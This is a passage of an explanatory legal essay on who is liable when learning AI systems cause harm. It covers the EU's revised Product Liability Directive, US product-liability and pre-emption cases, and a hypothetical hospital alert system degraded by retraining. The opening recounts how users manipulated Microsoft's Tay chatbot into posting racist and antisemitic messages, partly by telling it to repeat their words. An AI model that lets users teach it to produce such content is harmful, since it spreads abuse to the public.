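Users can also teach a system to do harm. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users, and its similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, attributed the failure to a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system, but wrote that the company took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

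Microsoft was responsible for what its chatbot Tay learned, even though the users deserved blame too. They could teach Tay only because Microsoft let strangers shape its behaviour on a public network where abuse was common. Microsoft couldn't have predicted Tay's exact messages, but it could have predicted that some people would try to provoke offensive ones. The same reasoning applies to the developer of a coding agent that learns from its users, some of whom may want to teach it unsafe habits.

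### Liability without fault in the EU

From 9 December 2026, an injured person in the EU should be able to claim compensation from a software maker without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

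The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) quotes the accompanying recital, under which a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". On compensation, this largely rejects Matthias's conclusion.

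Izquierdo Grau would apply the learning provision only to generative AI, because he thinks other systems don't change after release. Article 7 contains no such restriction. The distinction is also doubtful, because the hospital's alert system can learn from its patients without being generative AI, and a generative model can have fixed weights.

Article 7 also helps the hospital's patients, because courts must consider any failure by a product to prevent damage if that is its purpose. But a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so a patient who shows only that last month's version would have raised the alarm has not yet proved a defect.

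Legal scholars have suggested different tests for when learning makes a product defective. One that Izquierdo Grau describes is whether the ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same task. Another is whether the maker had a reasonable alternative. After the update that cut its detection rate to 86%, the alert system still misses 10 fewer patients a year than doctors alone would, but a court might not call this a substantial reduction. The update fails the second test more clearly, because the maker could have kept the 90% version.

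### Updates, defences and the burden of proof

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the maker's control. A maker generally keeps this control while it can still send updates. It may therefore be liable both for a bad weekly update to the alert system and for leaving a locked version in use after drift has made it unsafe.

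The maker still has a state-of-knowledge defence if, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. What the maker itself knew doesn't matter. The defence could be hard to apply to rare faults. Ruling out a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 would take 30 years of the hospital's cases. The method for finding such a fault exists, but courts will have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when finding it requires a test on that scale.

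A patient could find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a model that has since changed several times, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. If the patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

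The directive still leaves gaps for systems that learn. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period. The directive relies on product safety law to define such a modification where that law sets a threshold, and under the EU's AI Act, learning that a provider planned in advance doesn't count as one. Suppose a maker sells a system in January 2027 and updates it every week under such a plan. If a new update injures a patient in March 2037, the patient might have no claim under the directive, even though the faulty version was only days old. The European Law Institute proposed an exception to the time limit for damage from machine learning, but legislators didn't adopt it.

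The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. Matthias's executive would get nothing for the missed meeting, and most people offended by Tay's messages would have no claim either.

### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will probably miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

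The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties by itself. If a country has no new law yet, a patient there would have to sue a maker under the old one, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries may also differ on the state-of-knowledge defence, which Germany keeps for most products and Finland excludes.

The directive mainly concerns those who make or supply products. Claims against hospitals and doctors over their use of AI depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

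Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development too. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and use systems, and does little to compensate the people those systems injure. The new directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing, because a maker can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

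### American law

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so patients mostly sue under state law. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant was careless. A product liability claim concerns defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. In many states, a patient who claims the design was defective must show that the maker had a reasonable alternative. For a bad update, the previous version would be an obvious candidate.

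American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, as long as the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court.

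Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the system didn't cause it, or that someone else was also at fault.

Makers of some medical devices have much stronger protection, because federal law can override (pre-empt) state claims. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims about the safety of devices with full premarket approval, because such claims would add to requirements the FDA had already set. A patient can still sue if the maker broke those requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

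Most AI devices have only 510(k) clearance, which rests on equivalence to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker lead, the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared this way, largely because the FDA had reviewed its equivalence rather than its safety. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full approval, compared with 20 on a clearance.

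It isn't clear how these rules apply to an update made under an authorised change control plan. If the device has full approval, the maker could argue that the plan is part of what the FDA approved, so *Riegel* would block a claim that the maker should have used a stricter test, because that claim would add to the federal requirements. The patient could reply that the FDA never examined the updated version, and that the plan allowed the update but didn't require it. A claim that the maker skipped one of the plan's tests would have a better chance, because it would enforce the FDA's conditions rather than add to them.

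For a cleared device, *Lohr* suggests that most claims would survive. The maker might still argue that the FDA's review was more like a full approval because the FDA had set specific performance requirements in the plan. The more exact the FDA makes an error budget, the stronger this argument becomes. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that an authorised plan doesn't block claims for compensation.

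### One missed patient

Suppose a European hospital buys the alert system in 2027 and retrains it every week on its own patients. In March 2028, a patient arrives with the condition. The 14th local version raises no alarm, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient suffers permanent harm. The hospital later finds that the original version would have raised the alarm.

The claim against the maker depends partly on who authorised the retraining. If the maker supplied the retraining software and agreed to its use, the local versions remain within its control. It then can't escape liability just because the fault appeared after the sale. The patient still has to prove a defect, and can point to the maker's stated detection rate and to the system's purpose of preventing this kind of harm.

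If the hospital retrained the system without the maker's agreement, the hospital may be liable as its maker. Article 8 makes anyone liable as the maker if they substantially modify a product outside the original maker's control and then supply it or put it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new risk or increases an existing one. The hospital might reply that it changed the system only for its own patients, and a public hospital might add that it wasn't acting commercially. Courts haven't yet settled when such arguments succeed.

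Even then, the original maker might still be liable. If it could still send updates, the patient could argue that it should have supplied one that blocked unsafe retraining. The maker could answer that it had no way of knowing what the hospital had done.

The patient could also sue the hospital for negligence. The strongest evidence would be that the hospital trained the system on records that listed undiagnosed patients as healthy, released the new version without testing it, or ignored a monitor's alarm. In the US, the patient would probably have to rely on this claim, because courts generally treat hospitals as service providers and don't apply strict product liability to them.

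A claim against the doctor would depend on what a competent doctor would have done with the same information. If the patient had obvious symptoms, the lack of an alarm is a poor excuse for sending them home. If the symptoms were vague and the hospital had told its staff to rely on the system, most of the fault lies with the hospital. The doctor also can't be expected to know that the system had become less sensitive that week unless someone told them.

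Under the EU directive, a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker has to pay the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the hospital or the doctor under national law. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out how to divide responsibility among three parties who all know more about the system.

### Why version records matter

If the hospital hadn't been able to rerun the original version, the patient would have had much less evidence. Suppose updates add 10 misses in a year to the 100 that the original system would have made. A missed patient who knows only these totals has a 9% chance (10 in 110) of being one of the 10. Courts usually require more than 50%, so on those figures alone all 110 would fail to prove that an update harmed them, including the 10 it did harm.

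Running the original version on each patient's stored data could identify the 10. To make that possible, someone has to keep:

- every version, with its alarm threshold and other settings
- the data that each patient's version received, its output, and whether staff saw it
- the training and test data for each update, the test results, and the name of whoever approved the release

Weekly updates for 10 years would produce about 520 versions, which is manageable. A system that changes after every patient would produce 100,000 versions a year at this hospital. Instead of storing every version, its maker could keep occasional copies, every later training case in order, and any random numbers the software used, and rebuild the version used for a given patient from these records.

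Even with a perfect record of the software, the patient still has to show that an alarm would have prevented the harm. If doctors act on 90% of alarms and early treatment prevents the harm in 60% of those cases, the chance that an alarm would have prevented it is 54%, which is enough for a court that requires more than 50%. If doctors act on only 80% of alarms, the chance falls to 48% and the claim fails. The outcome could therefore depend on the hospital's records of how staff responded to other alarms.

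The EU directive gives makers a good reason to disclose these records but a weaker one to create them, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If a maker never kept the old versions, the patient may have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases and show that a defect was likely. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. But a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and a missed diagnosis may take years to be discovered. Companies should keep the logs for at least as long as the patient has the right to sue.

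### Harm within an authorised budget

Suppose a regulator has authorised the hospital's budget of 10 extra misses a year, and the maker has followed every condition. Updates cause 10 misses but catch 30 patients whom the old version would have missed.

The best argument for excusing the maker is that it did what the regulator allowed, and patients as a group are better off. If each miss costs €100,000 in compensation, the maker owes €1 million for the 10 misses its updates caused and earns nothing for the 30 they prevented, even though the updates reduced misses by 20 overall. It might stop updating the system, which would leave more patients undiagnosed. This argument is somewhat weaker if the maker is also liable for failing to send safety updates, because stopping would then expose it to claims too.

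The 10 harmed patients could reply that the benefit to the other 30 doesn't pay for their treatment. The regulator's decision that the risk was worth taking doesn't mean the unlucky patients should bear the cost. Excusing the maker would also remove its financial reason to prevent any of the 10 misses.

EU countries probably couldn't exempt the maker from liability for misses within the budget. Article 15 of the directive bars national law from limiting or excluding liability to an injured person. Article 11 protects a maker whose product was defective because it complied with a legal requirement, but a budget that permits up to 10 misses doesn't require any.

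Compensation without fault is a possible middle course, and the US has used it for vaccines. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several companies out of the market, and Congress feared shortages. In 1986 it set up a programme, funded by a tax on each dose, to pay people injured by certain vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove that a vaccine was defective. If their injury appears on an official list and began within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. In return, the law gives makers strong protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that this protection rules out claims over a vaccine's design.

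A learning system is harder to cover in this way because nobody can list its future errors. But a fund for the alert system could use version records instead of a list, and pay any patient whom the updated version missed but the original would have flagged. At €100,000 each, 10 payments a year would cost €10 for each of the hospital's 100,000 patients. Patients who were paid would avoid years in court, and the maker could predict its costs.

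Such a fund would draw an awkward line, because the 100 patients whom both versions missed could receive nothing even if their injuries were identical to those it covers. Its effect on safety would depend on how it raised money. The table shows what happens if the maker cuts the extra misses at this hospital from 10 a year to five.

| Rule for harm within the budget | Compensation for 10 misses | What the maker saves by preventing five |
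|---|---|---|
| Excuse the maker | None from the maker | Nothing |
| Fund with equal contributions from 100 makers | €1 million | €5,000 |
| Fund that charges each maker for its own errors | €1 million | €500,000 |
| Charge the maker through the courts | Up to €1 million, if every patient can prove a claim | Up to €500,000 |

A fund that charges makers for their own errors looks best where version records are good enough to identify the harmed patients. It compensates them without a lawsuit and still rewards the maker for preventing harm. Where records are poor, it's unclear whom the fund should pay, and full liability with a presumption against the maker would give the maker a reason to keep better records. But a maker that stayed within its authorised budget and followed the plan shouldn't face fines or punitive damages for the 10 misses, though it might if it had hidden them or carried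 on after the 11th.

A small company might be unable to pay for all the harm if one bad update reached 100 hospitals before anyone noticed. At 10 misses per hospital, it would owe €100 million. Regulators could require insurance before a release expands, which would give insurers their own reason to ask for small early stages and a working way to restore the old version. Article 8 also lets EU countries use compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably funded without public money.
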